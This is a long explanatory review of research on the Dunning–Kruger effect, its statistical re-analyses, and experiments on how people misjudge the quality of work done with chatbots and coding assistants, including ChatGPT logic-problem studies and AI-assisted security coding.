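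An experiment with first-year nursing students, also in Dunning's chapter, comes closer to measuring a hit rate. The students dressed a wound, then watched a video of their work with an instructor. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors saw more than six. Of the mistakes the instructors saw, the students noticed 92% of those involving gloves, but only 24% of those involving cleaning solutions and 15% of those involving swabs.

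The same students made all these errors in the same kind of five-minute task, yet their ability to spot them ranged from excellent to very poor. A single score for such a student's "judgement" would be misleading. Someone who reliably catches a chatbot's errors about gloves may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they would also notice its errors about swabs.

### Why better answers can look wrong

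Dunning later turned to how people judge those who know more than they do. In *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of this research, Dunning (2015) argues that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, and so fail to recognise genius and superior ideas in others. He calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator", and the resulting failure the "Cassandra quandary", presumably after the Trojan prophet who was always right but never believed.

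In a made-up example, someone marks 20-question grammar tests using their own beliefs, which are right on 12 questions and wrong on the other eight.

- A friend with exactly the same beliefs gets 20 out of 20, though the true score is 12.
- A weaker student, who gets eight of the marker's 12 right and makes different mistakes everywhere else, gets 8. This is the true score.
- A student who answers everything correctly gets 12.

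The marker can see that the weaker student is weak, because that student's errors are on questions the marker understands. But to the marker, the perfect student seems to have made eight mistakes and looks much worse than the friend. If a chatbot had taken the test, the marker would have marked it down for its better answers in the same way.

Real people are less rigid than this, because they are unsure of some of their beliefs and a good explanation can change their minds. The low scorers in Study 3 gave somewhat higher marks to better tests, which someone applying a mostly wrong answer key might not have done. But Study 3 is only weak evidence for the Cassandra quandary, because it can't separate the effect of knowing little from the effect of judging people who know more. To separate them, researchers would need to have the same people judge work both above and below their own level.

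Dunning's *Vita* (2025), a CV dated August 2025, still lists the dedicated paper, "The Cassandra quandary", as in preparation, along with a paper by Han and Dunning on who can distinguish good advice from bad. The idea is plausible and follows quite directly from the original argument, but for now it has much less evidence behind it than the finding that low scorers overestimate themselves.

According to the 2015 review, asking a crowd can mislead when too few people recognise the best idea. In the Academy lecture, Dunning described asking people which of four statements gave Africa's location. Only 24% knew that it lies mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. With four options, at least one wrong answer must have been more popular, so a vote would have picked a wrong one. A novice who asks several friends whether a chatbot is right may have the same problem.

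Experts also miss some of their own errors. Han and Dunning compared how confident experts and non-experts were in each of their answers. According to the John Templeton Foundation, experts were less overconfident on average, but only because they got more answers right. On the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts.

Dunning told Nautilus that experts are better at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones. This is compatible with experts being more confident than novices when they are wrong. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of right answers and 75% sure of wrong ones, while a novice is 65% and 60% sure. The expert's confidence drops by 20 points on wrong answers and the novice's by only 5, but the expert is still more confident in the wrong answers than the novice is. Anyone who relies on an expert to check a chatbot should therefore be careful about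 treating the expert's certainty as proof, especially if the expert and the chatbot could make the same mistake.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Web search let psychologists study people who could get answers without knowing them. Most of these experiments measure what people think they know unaided, rather than whether they can recognise a bad search result.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil published nine such experiments in 2015. People who had searched online for explanations, such as why golf balls have dimples, then rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated topics than people who had not searched. Their searches could hardly have taught them about those topics. The effect persisted when the researchers matched the groups for time spent and for what they read, and even when a search turned up nothing useful.

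People who had just used Google seem to have really thought that more of the knowledge was in their heads. Another possibility is that they took "how well could you explain this?" to include looking it up. To test this, Fisher and colleagues asked how active people expected their brains to be while they answered unrelated questions, since Google could not supply brain activity. People who had searched expected more activity than people who had not, and they understood more activity as a sign of better explanations.

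*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reported eight more experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, according to PsyPost, participants answered ten general knowledge questions either alone or with Google, then filled in a questionnaire about their own cognitive abilities. Those who had used Google thought more highly of their memory. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, searching could also make people overconfident about what they would remember in future.

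But the people without Google had just struggled through a quiz, which might have lowered their opinion of themselves. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* describes two experiments in which a hard quiz led people to lower their estimates of their knowledge, intelligence and memory. Some of the difference between the groups in Ward's first experiment may therefore have come from the quiz lowering one group's self-ratings rather than Google raising the other's.

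A fairer comparison is with people who get the same information without searching for it. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) made this comparison in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations still rated their ability to explain things higher than people who only read the same explanations. This replicates the main finding of Fisher and colleagues, and a discouraging quiz can't explain it.

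The most useful numbers on confidence in particular answers come from *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, an online experiment in which people answered questions before and after searching the web. Searching raised accuracy from 70% to 83%. Of 905 answers, 161 went from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. Searching also made people more confident in their answers, whether or not they were right.

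| Share who were confident or very confident | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| People with a correct answer | 61.6% | 95.5% |
| People with an incorrect answer | 55.3% | 82.0% |

There were fewer wrong answers after the search, and confidence was slightly better at separating them from right ones. If we treat people as either confident or not, the AUC rose from about 0.53 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. But if people had rechecked only the answers they weren't confident about, they would have rechecked 45% of the wrong answers given before the search and only 18% of those given after it.

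It isn't clear how far any of this carries over to systems that people talk to. *Mind or Machine?* compared search engines with digital agents, which look up information in conversation with the user. Using a search engine raised people's ratings of their own cognitive ability, but using a digital agent did not. In a second experiment, people who used a more humanlike agent may have rated themselves lower than people who worked alone. Perhaps people find it easier to remember that an answer came from somewhere else when its source seems like another person.

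## Statistical re-analyses: is the overconfidence of poor performers real?

Most of the dispute about the Dunning–Kruger effect concerns one kind of graph. Researchers give people a test, ask how they think they did, and sort them into four equal groups by score. They then plot each group's average result beside its average estimate. People often give their estimate as a percentile, the percentage of other people they think they beat. In Kruger and Dunning's 1999 paper, the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at the 62nd. The top quarter scored at about the 87th and put themselves in the low 70s.

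Kruger and Dunning took the large gap at the bottom as a sign that low scorers can't see their own mistakes. Critics reply that the same graph could appear even if low scorers saw their mistakes as well as everyone else.

### How the graph can mislead

Suppose that nobody who takes a test has any idea how they did, and that everyone guesses the 65th percentile.

| Group | Average actual percentile | Average guess | Error |
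|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

The bottom quarter seem oblivious and the top quarter only slightly modest, although all of them know equally little about how well they did. The top quarter's scores just happen to be closer to the number everyone guessed.

Real estimates can come close to this. On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter averaged 10 right answers out of 20 and the highest-scoring quarter averaged 17, but both groups thought they had about 14, according to the website Social Science Space.

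The guess in the example is above 50 because people tend to rate themselves as better than average (the better-than-average effect). *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average. This general optimism makes the bottom quarter look worse at judging themselves than the top quarter. If everyone guessed the 35th percentile instead, the top quarter would be off by 52 points and the bottom quarter by only 22.

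People usually have some idea how they did, so their estimates rise a little with their scores. But as long as estimates and scores don't match perfectly, regression to the mean will make low scorers overestimate themselves relative to everyone else. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, compare this to height and weight. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 won't be exactly the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height. That difference needs no special explanation, and the critics think psychologists have mistakenly looked for one in the case of low scorers.

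Luck in the test makes this worse. Suppose two students both know that they usually get 12 questions out of 20 right, so each estimates a score of 12. One has a bad day and scores 9, and the other has a good day and scores 15. The researcher puts the first in a low-scoring group and records an overestimate of three, and puts the second in a high-scoring group and records an underestimate of three. The researcher is using the same score to sort people and to calculate how wrong they were, a problem McIntosh and Della Sala call "double dipping".

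Scores also have a minimum and a maximum. Someone who got 2 out of 20 can underestimate their score by at most 2 but overestimate it by as much as 18, so a careless guess will nearly always be too high. The bottom quarter in Kruger and Dunning's card-puzzle study got almost nothing right, so they could hardly have underestimated their scores.

Critics call the combination of uncertain estimates and general optimism "noise plus bias". Even if this combination causes the overestimation, the overestimation is real. A student who expects to score 14 and scores 10 has still done worse than expected.

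### Correcting for luck

Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Mueller made the statistical case in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They reproduced the usual pattern but found no evidence that any of the measures they tested explained it. Once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, low scorers' errors were no longer larger than high scorers'.

Ehrlinger and colleagues, who included both Kruger and Dunning, answered with data from a real psychology exam. The bottom quarter of the 124 students thought they were at the 61st percentile when they were at the 15th. They also expected 30.4 points out of 40 and got 22.2, so they misjudged their own work as well as their classmates'. The class sat a second exam five weeks later, and students' ranks on the two exams correlated at 0.52. Ehrlinger and colleagues used this correlation to estimate how much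 of a student's rank was luck. After they corrected for luck, the bottom quarter's overestimation, which they put at 49 percentile points, fell by only about 5.

That is good evidence that luck in the exam explains little of the overestimation. However, the correction could not have removed most of it even if the critics were right about everything else. It makes the line relating estimates to actual ranks steeper:

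corrected slope = observed slope / reliability

Based on the averages for the top and bottom quarters, estimates rose by only about 0.17 points for each point of actual rank. Dividing by the reliability of 0.52 gives a slope of 0.32, which is still fairly flat. The bottom quarter were 34 points below the class average, so the steeper slope lowers their expected estimate by about 34 × 0.15, or 5 points. In the imaginary class where everyone guesses the 65th percentile, the slope is zero and stays zero whatever the reliability. The correction would remove none of the 52 points of overestimation, although nobody in that class has more insight than anybody else.

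In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), a reply to McIntosh and Della Sala, Dunning cites a neater way to avoid double dipping. Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then checked how accurately they estimated their scores on a new exam. The weaker students' overestimation shrank somewhat but did not go away. This method accounts for luck in the exam, but it too leaves the noise in people's estimates, so it can't show why weaker students overestimate.

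### Paying people to be accurate

Low scorers might know how badly they did and not want to admit it. To test this, Ehrlinger and colleagues gave 46 gun owners at a shooting competition a ten-question quiz on firearms and gun safety. Some could earn an extra $10 if their average confidence came within five percentage points of their actual score. The money didn't make people's estimates more accurate, and the low scorers who were offered it were, if anything, more overconfident than those who weren't.

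In a second experiment, with higher stakes, 57 undergraduates took a 20-question logic test. The experimenter showed some of them a pile of hundred-dollar bills and promised $100 to anyone who could say exactly how many questions they had got right. Nobody won the money, and among the bottom quarter of scorers, those offered it judged their scores no more accurately than those who weren't.

Vanity is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. But these experiments don't favour the double curse over noise plus bias, because on both accounts low scorers don't know how well they did, and paying them won't change that.

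### Harder tests can reverse the pattern

Burson, Larrick and Klayman showed in 2006 that the graph's shape depends a lot on how hard the test feels, which it should not if the graph measured insight. In one of their experiments, as McIntosh and Della Sala describe it, they made a quiz harder by demanding very precise answers. Nearly everyone then thought they had done badly compared with others, so the worst performers were fairly accurate about their rank and the best greatly underestimated theirs. If we interpreted this graph the way Kruger and Dunning interpreted theirs, we would have to conclude that skilled people lacked insight.

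Ehrlinger and colleagues objected that Burson's group had chosen unfamiliar tasks, such as trivia and a word game, and had made them unusually easy or hard. They added that Kruger and Dunning's tests were far from easy. The average student got 66% right on the grammar test and 49% on the card puzzles, and low scorers still overestimated themselves. This is a fair point about actual difficulty, but Burson's argument is about how hard a test seems, and the card puzzles probably seem easy to someone who has misunderstood them.

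Burson and colleagues mainly studied how people rank themselves against others. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call ranking oneself too high "overplacement" and distinguish it from overestimating one's own score. A student can know which questions they got wrong without knowing how the rest of the class did. The double curse predicts that poor performers will misjudge their own scores. Ehrlinger and colleagues found such errors on the psychology exam and at a debating tournament, where the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their rounds but had won 22%. The researchers also pooled earlier data and concluded that poor performers overplace themselves mainly because they misjudge their own work, not other people's.

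### Looking for noisier insight

A better test is whether low scorers' estimates are less informative than other people's, not just too high. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested this with 929 members of the public, who rated their own intelligence and took a test of abstract reasoning. If less able people know less about their ability, their self-ratings should be more scattered around the overall trend. The researchers used the Glejser test to check whether how far self-ratings fall from the trend changes with ability, and they also checked whether the line relating self-ratings to ability bends. They found neither a significant change in scatter nor a bend.

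Gignac and Zajenkowski may have found this null result because of how they converted self-ratings into IQ scores. People marked one of 25 boxes running from low to high intelligence, which the researchers converted to evenly spaced IQs from 40 to 160. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that someone who marks box 20 probably means they are smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. The conversion gave that person an IQ of 135, which is higher than 99% of people.

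The choice of conversion can change the errors considerably. For a person with an IQ of 84.5 who marks box 10, the researchers' conversion gives a self-rating of 85 and an error of half a point, whereas Hiller's gives 96 and an error of 11.5. For a person with an IQ of 115.5 who marks box 23, the error is 34.5 points with the researchers' conversion and 3.5 with Hiller's. So the original method could make large errors look small among less able people and small errors look large among abler ones. Hiller didn't rerun the analysis and admits to guessing what people meant by their marks, so the question is still open.

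The study also tests the double curse only indirectly, because it asked people to rate their general intelligence. Someone can misjudge how intelligent they are and still be good at noticing when they have got a particular puzzle wrong.

The strongest statistical evidence on Dunning's side comes from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. They repeated two of the 1999 studies online with about 3,500 people in each. One group answered 20 grammar questions. The other answered 20 logic problems of the sort found in law-school admission tests, which give a short passage and ask what follows from it or whether its reasoning holds up. (Researchers have since used these people as a comparison group for AI users.)

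| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimated score | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Average estimated percentile | 58 | 52 |

Jansen and colleagues modelled each person as a sensible statistician. Before the test, the person has some belief about their ability. For each question they form a view about whether they got it right, and that view is wrong with probability ε. If p is the chance that someone of a given ability answers a question correctly, the chance that they think they did is

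(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The two terms cover right answers the person recognises as right and wrong answers they mistake for right. The person then combines these judgements with their earlier belief to estimate their score. An ε of zero means they judge every answer correctly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

Even with perfect insight, low scorers in the model overestimate themselves a little, because a person who expected to do reasonably well will attribute part of a bad result to hard questions. The effect grows when insight is poor, even if it is equally poor for everyone. Suppose two people with the same insight each misjudge 40% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, then count the answers they think are right. Someone with 5 right answers out of 20 will recognise 3 of them and mistake 6 of the 15 wrong ones for right, so they will estimate 9, which is 4 too high.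 Someone with 15 right answers will estimate 11, which is 4 too low.

Jansen and colleagues therefore compared a version of the model in which ε was the same for everyone with one in which it could fall as scores rose, as the double curse predicts. The second version fitted better in both studies, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. In its best fit for grammar, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 0.5 to 0.35.

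This supports the idea that low scorers have noisier insight, but the difference is modest. On these figures, even the best scorers misjudged about a third of their answers, and letting ε vary reduced the model's squared error by only 1% to 2%. Detecting the difference took thousands of people, and when Jansen and colleagues replotted their results by quartile, the two versions of the model were hard to tell apart. The evidence is also indirect, because they inferred ε from the total each person thought they had scored and never asked people which of their answers were right.

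### Telling right answers from wrong ones

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, did ask people about their confidence in each answer. They had 151 students and graduates solve puzzles by choosing which of two pieces completed a grid of shapes. They measured skill on 48 puzzles and everything else on another 90, so that no answer was used for both. People rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of the 90 puzzles and estimated their overall performance at the end.

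The less skilled people overestimated themselves more, as usual. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (the correlation between performance on the puzzles and discrimination was 0.66). Both findings fit Kruger and Dunning's account. But when McIntosh and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the pattern, poor performance accounted for all of it, and differences in metacognition had a weak effect in the opposite direction. They concluded that their results refute the double curse as an explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

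McIntosh and Della Sala describe an earlier experiment by McIntosh's group that makes the separation easier to see. People pointed at dots on a touchscreen and judged each attempt. The researchers then gave inaccurate people bigger dots and accurate people smaller ones, so everyone hit about half. The inaccurate people no longer overestimated their success more than the others did, but they still had less insight into their individual attempts.

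Even if the critics are right about the graph, less skilled people may still be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the claim that matters to a chatbot's user. Researchers can test this by measuring people's hit and false alarm rates when they judge answers, without asking them for an overall score or sorting them into quarters. McIntosh and colleagues regard the link between skill and discrimination as "relatively uninteresting", since people who lack the information to solve a puzzle will also lack the information to know whether they solved it. But novices face this same problem when they judge a chatbot's answers.

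Their other results suggest that less skilled people lacked knowledge of the puzzles, not a separate ability to monitor themselves, because they used the information they had about as efficiently as skilled people did. Skilled and less skilled people were about equally unsure of their wrong answers, with average confidence below 2.5 out of 4, but skilled people were much surer of their right ones. If people judged a chatbot's answers in the same way, novices would doubt good and bad answers alike, and might know that they couldn't tell them apart.

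That may be too hopeful for subjects in which people hold mistaken beliefs. Many people have a wrong theory about how money grows, while few have one about grids of shapes. Dunning's 2022 reply uses the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. The investment grows to £265, but people who assume it grows by the same amount each year say £200 and are quite confident. Dunning reports that the Dunning–Kruger effect is strongest where people share such systematic misconceptions.

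Dunning also cites a study of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, which doesn't use percentiles or quarters. Of the 36 who failed the assessment, only three (8%) realised it at the time, and 17 (47%) did after watching a video of themselves. But Dunning doesn't say how many of the 59 who passed thought they had failed. If that was also 8%, the students' judgements at the time carried no information about who had passed, and the low rate among those who failed would just reflect that nearly everyone expected to pass.

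Even a complete set of such figures would cover only people judging their own work, so finding out how often novices catch a chatbot's errors requires experiments with AI answers.

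## Experiments on how people rate their own work done with AI

People can misjudge the quality of work they did with a chatbot because they accepted particular answers that were wrong, as the double curse predicts, or because they are wrong about how reliable the chatbot is in general. In most experiments, participants estimate only the final result, so their estimates mix the two kinds of mistake.

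The best-known of these experiments come from a team led by Aalto University in Finland. For the preprint *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people the same 20 law-school logic problems that Jansen and colleagues had used, but with ChatGPT on the screen beside the problems. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the work in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Koch's summary of the published version gives the same sample sizes as the preprint and, in round numbers, the same results.

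### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Participants used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They had to send it at least one prompt per problem and could send as many as they liked. After each problem, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had got right using the AI.

In the first study, 246 people averaged 12.98 right answers but thought they had averaged 16.50, an overestimate of about 3.5. Jansen's participants, who had no help, averaged 9.45, and ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. The people in the first study therefore did much better than the unaided sample but slightly worse than they would have done by submitting ChatGPT's answers.

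Fernandes and colleagues point out that 55% of participants beat ChatGPT, but the margins were small. Those 136 people all scored 14, 15 or 16, and 59 of them scored 14, a third of a point above the model's average. On average, participants estimated their own score at more than 16, the highest score anyone achieved.

No one scored above 16, which also suggests that people seldom corrected the model's mistakes. Unaided people get nearly half of these problems right, so if participants had often overruled ChatGPT's wrong answers while keeping its right ones, a few of the 246 should have reached 17 or 18. Most don't seem to have tried, since about three-quarters of the roughly 12,000 prompts were more or less copies of the problem text, and 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI's answers.

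Another 31 people described ChatGPT as a partner, with phrases such as "we did this". They scored about the same as the heavy reliers (13.1 against 13.0) but estimated their own scores higher (18.2 against 16.8). The group was small and its members chose how to work with ChatGPT, so this is only weak evidence that feeling involved makes people more confident.

### Overrating the AI

Before and after the problems, participants also estimated how they would do without ChatGPT and how ChatGPT would do without them.

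| Number right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Own score without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (Jansen's sample) |
| ChatGPT's score alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

People overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four questions, slightly more than they overestimated their joint score. Much of their error may therefore have been about the AI, though Fernandes and colleagues did not test this directly. Someone who copies every answer and believes that ChatGPT gets about 17 out of 20 right will sensibly estimate their own score at about 17, even without an inflated opinion of their own reasoning.

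(The average of 17.7 is a little unreliable. The answers vary more than is possible on a scale from 0 to 20, so a few people must have typed higher numbers. But two of the four score groups show no sign of this, and they averaged 17.7 and 18.0.)

The timing of the estimates supports this explanation. Before seeing the test problems, people expected to get 16.0 right with ChatGPT, and after working through all 20, their estimate had changed by only half a point. Most of the overestimation was there from the start, so it can't have come from being fooled by particular answers.

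But during the task people raised their estimate of ChatGPT's score by about one question, although they had already overrated it and nobody told them which answers were right. Perhaps its wrong answers looked convincing. That would be an example of the double curse, but on these figures it would explain only a small part of the error.

### Comparing people with and without AI

The first study had no comparison group of its own, but Jansen's participants, working without ChatGPT, had overestimated their scores by only about 1.4 questions on the same problems. ChatGPT therefore seemed to have more than doubled the overestimation. The second study recruited 250 people to work with ChatGPT and 250 to work without it, and promised everyone extra money for estimating their score accurately.

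| | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Average score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so in this comparison they overestimated themselves by almost the same amount with or without it. The statistics in the preprint imply a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 0.7 questions for the difference in overestimation, which is consistent with a modest effect in either direction but not with a doubling of the overestimate.

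People overestimated their performance both with and without AI, but many press accounts gave the impression that AI use was the cause. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* said that using AI "causes users to significantly overestimate their abilities". Aalto University's news item about the research made a similar claim in its headline.

The two studies differed mainly in their unaided groups. Jansen's unaided participants and the new ones had similar average scores (9.5 and 9.7), but Jansen's thought they had got 10.9 right and the new ones thought 13.6. The promise of money may have contributed, or the way each team recruited people and worded its questions. Since unaided estimates can differ by nearly three questions between two samples given the same problems, it is risky to compare AI users with people from a different experiment.

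The second study's comparison isn't perfect either. Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only 5 of the 250 in the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush probably score badly and may also estimate their own performance carelessly, so removing more of them from one group could have shifted the result.

Both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount, but people using ChatGPT expected a smaller share of the mistakes they made, which matters when deciding whether to check their work. People without ChatGPT got 10.3 problems wrong on average and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, which is 62% of the true number. People with ChatGPT got 6.7 wrong and thought they had got 2.9 wrong, which is 43%.

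The slider ratings suggest the opposite. If we treat them as percentages, although the slider wasn't labeled as a percentage scale, average confidence was about 18 points higher than accuracy with ChatGPT and about 27 points higher without it.

Both groups were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People with ChatGPT averaged 86 out of 100 on the slider for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, while people without it averaged 78 and 73. Both groups' AUCs were not far above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Since most participants with ChatGPT seem to have adopted its answers, their AUC is also a rough measure of how well they judged those answers. The unaided group's AUC was similar, but this doesn't prove that judging ChatGPT's answers is as hard as judging one's own, because the two groups made different mistakes.

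### Whether the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared

Fernandes and colleagues also concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. They based this on a statistical model in which everyone has a skill θ, and

share of answers right = Φ(θ)

share they think are right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here Φ is a curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) equal to one half. The bias b is general optimism, and a positive b raises everyone's estimate. Fernandes and colleagues call σ metacognitive noise. When σ is above 1, dividing by it pulls estimates towards the middle, so low scorers' estimates rise and high scorers' fall. They count a pattern as the Dunning–Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

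In the second study, σ was 1.53 for people without ChatGPT and 1.13 for people with it. The 95% interval for those with ChatGPT, 0.93 to 1.36, includes 1, so Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect was absent. In the first study, σ was 1.01 for the AI users and 1.78 for Jansen's participants.

The second study's values imply the following estimates for someone who gets 5 out of 20 and someone who gets 15.

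| | Estimate at a score of 5 | Estimate at a score of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ChatGPT (b = 0.75, σ = 1.53) | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| With ChatGPT (b = 0.63, σ = 1.13) | 9.7 | 17.5 |
| With ChatGPT if σ were exactly 1 | 9.6 | 18.1 |

Even in the last row, where the effect is absent by the authors' definition, the low scorer overestimates by 4.6 questions and the high scorer by 3.1, because estimates have less room to rise near the top of the scale. The effect was still present by the usual definition, which is that low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, and it appeared clearly among the first study's AI users.

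| Score group | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The difference between the lowest and highest groups was statistically significant in both studies. Fernandes and colleagues argue that general optimism alone could produce it, which is reasonable and resembles what critics have long argued about the original effect. But Robin Welsch, a member of the research team, said in Aalto's news item that the effect "vanishes", which will mislead readers who don't know about the stricter definition.

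In the table, more than half the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, largely because they had the same ChatGPT. A novice and a strong reasoner who both paste in the problem and copy the answer will get similar scores and may be equally wrong about them. The scores are therefore a poor measure of who is good at logic, which makes it hard to test whether skilled people judge themselves better. Fernandes and colleagues make a similar point in their limitations, suggesting that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware" without removing the effect.

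The parameter σ is also a poor measure of whether novices have less insight than experts. Each group has a single σ, which describes how strongly estimates rise with skill across the whole group. In Jansen's model, people with low scores could misjudge their answers more often than people with high scores. A σ near 1 therefore doesn't show whether novices and experts were equally able to spot ChatGPT's mistakes.

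### People who say they understand AI

In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly also overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so self-rated understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Someone whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by less than one question more than someone with an average self-rating.

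In Aalto's news item, Welsch summed this up as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The participants rated their own AI literacy at the end of the study. Someone who tends to rate themselves highly would report both more understanding of AI and a better score, without either causing the other. People who claimed more technical understanding did no better at the problems, and in the second study they were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Testing participants' knowledge of AI would be more informative than asking them to rate it.

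The questionnaire also covered people's ability to evaluate AI critically and to use it in practice. These abilities were more weakly correlated with overestimation, at between 0.05 and 0.14. The finding is mostly about technical understanding, and someone who has that would not necessarily know how often GPT-4o gets a law-school problem wrong.

### Handing over different parts of a task

Other experiments suggest that AI's effect on self-assessment depends on what it does for the user. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of help with memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. People who handed over only judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both became underconfident.

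This partly conflicts with the second ChatGPT study, where people were no better at estimating their scores without AI than with it. One possible reason is that people working without AI already misjudged their scores on the logic problems so badly that using it could hardly make their estimates worse. The underconfidence is harder to explain. People who had done almost nothing themselves may have felt less entitled to be sure, but the many participants who simply copied from ChatGPT should have felt the same.

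Even people who use chatbots for reasoning tasks don't always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted their scores on a final test scored out of six, and every group underestimated itself on average. The group without AI scored 0.93 questions more than predicted, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant scored 0.53 more. The five groups did not differ significantly in this gap or in AUC, which was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary assistant.

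### Code that seems secure

In an influential early experiment, people using AI did worse than those without it but thought they had done better. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked 47 programmers, mostly students, to solve short computer security problems. Everyone could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model older than ChatGPT. The other 14 had no AI assistant.

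On four of the five problems that Perry and colleagues analysed, the AI group wrote secure code less often than the group without AI. When asked to sign a message so that its recipient could confirm who had sent it, 3% of the AI group wrote a secure solution, compared with 21% of the other group. Yet on every problem, the AI group rated their own code as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

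The participants' mistakes fit the double curse well. One participant asked the assistant to encrypt a message and got working code that didn't return an authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag wasn't needed because the code left it out. Another tested the assistant's code for signing messages and submitted it when the tests passed. The tests checked whether the function worked, which would not normally reveal the weakness in how its library generated random numbers.

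Both participants needed to know about a danger that wasn't mentioned in the code. A third participant, who described their JavaScript as very weak, said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did." That trust was reasonable for writing a working function, but much less so for writing a secure one.

The study's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so 21% is three people. On the encryption task, Perry and colleagues report that AI users who wrote insecure code rated its security at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for people who wrote insecure code without AI, but there were only two people in the latter group. Once the researchers controlled for experience and security training, the overall difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

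Coding assistants have improved a great deal since 2022, but security is still a weakness in later studies. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security code both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution either way. So any developer who was sure their code was secure was wrong, with or without AI. This looks more like the result of the second ChatGPT study than Perry's.

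*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers with different levels of experience, from people who learned to program well before AI tools were common to people who had used them throughout their careers. An engineer's experience group did not reliably predict how secure their code was. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for more experienced engineers. Years in the job are also a crude measure of knowledge, because a veteran programmer may never have learned much cryptography.

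### Time saved and time lost

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them, even when they know the work thoroughly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average, and had them list real tasks from those projects. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a virtual coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

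Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it took about 80.

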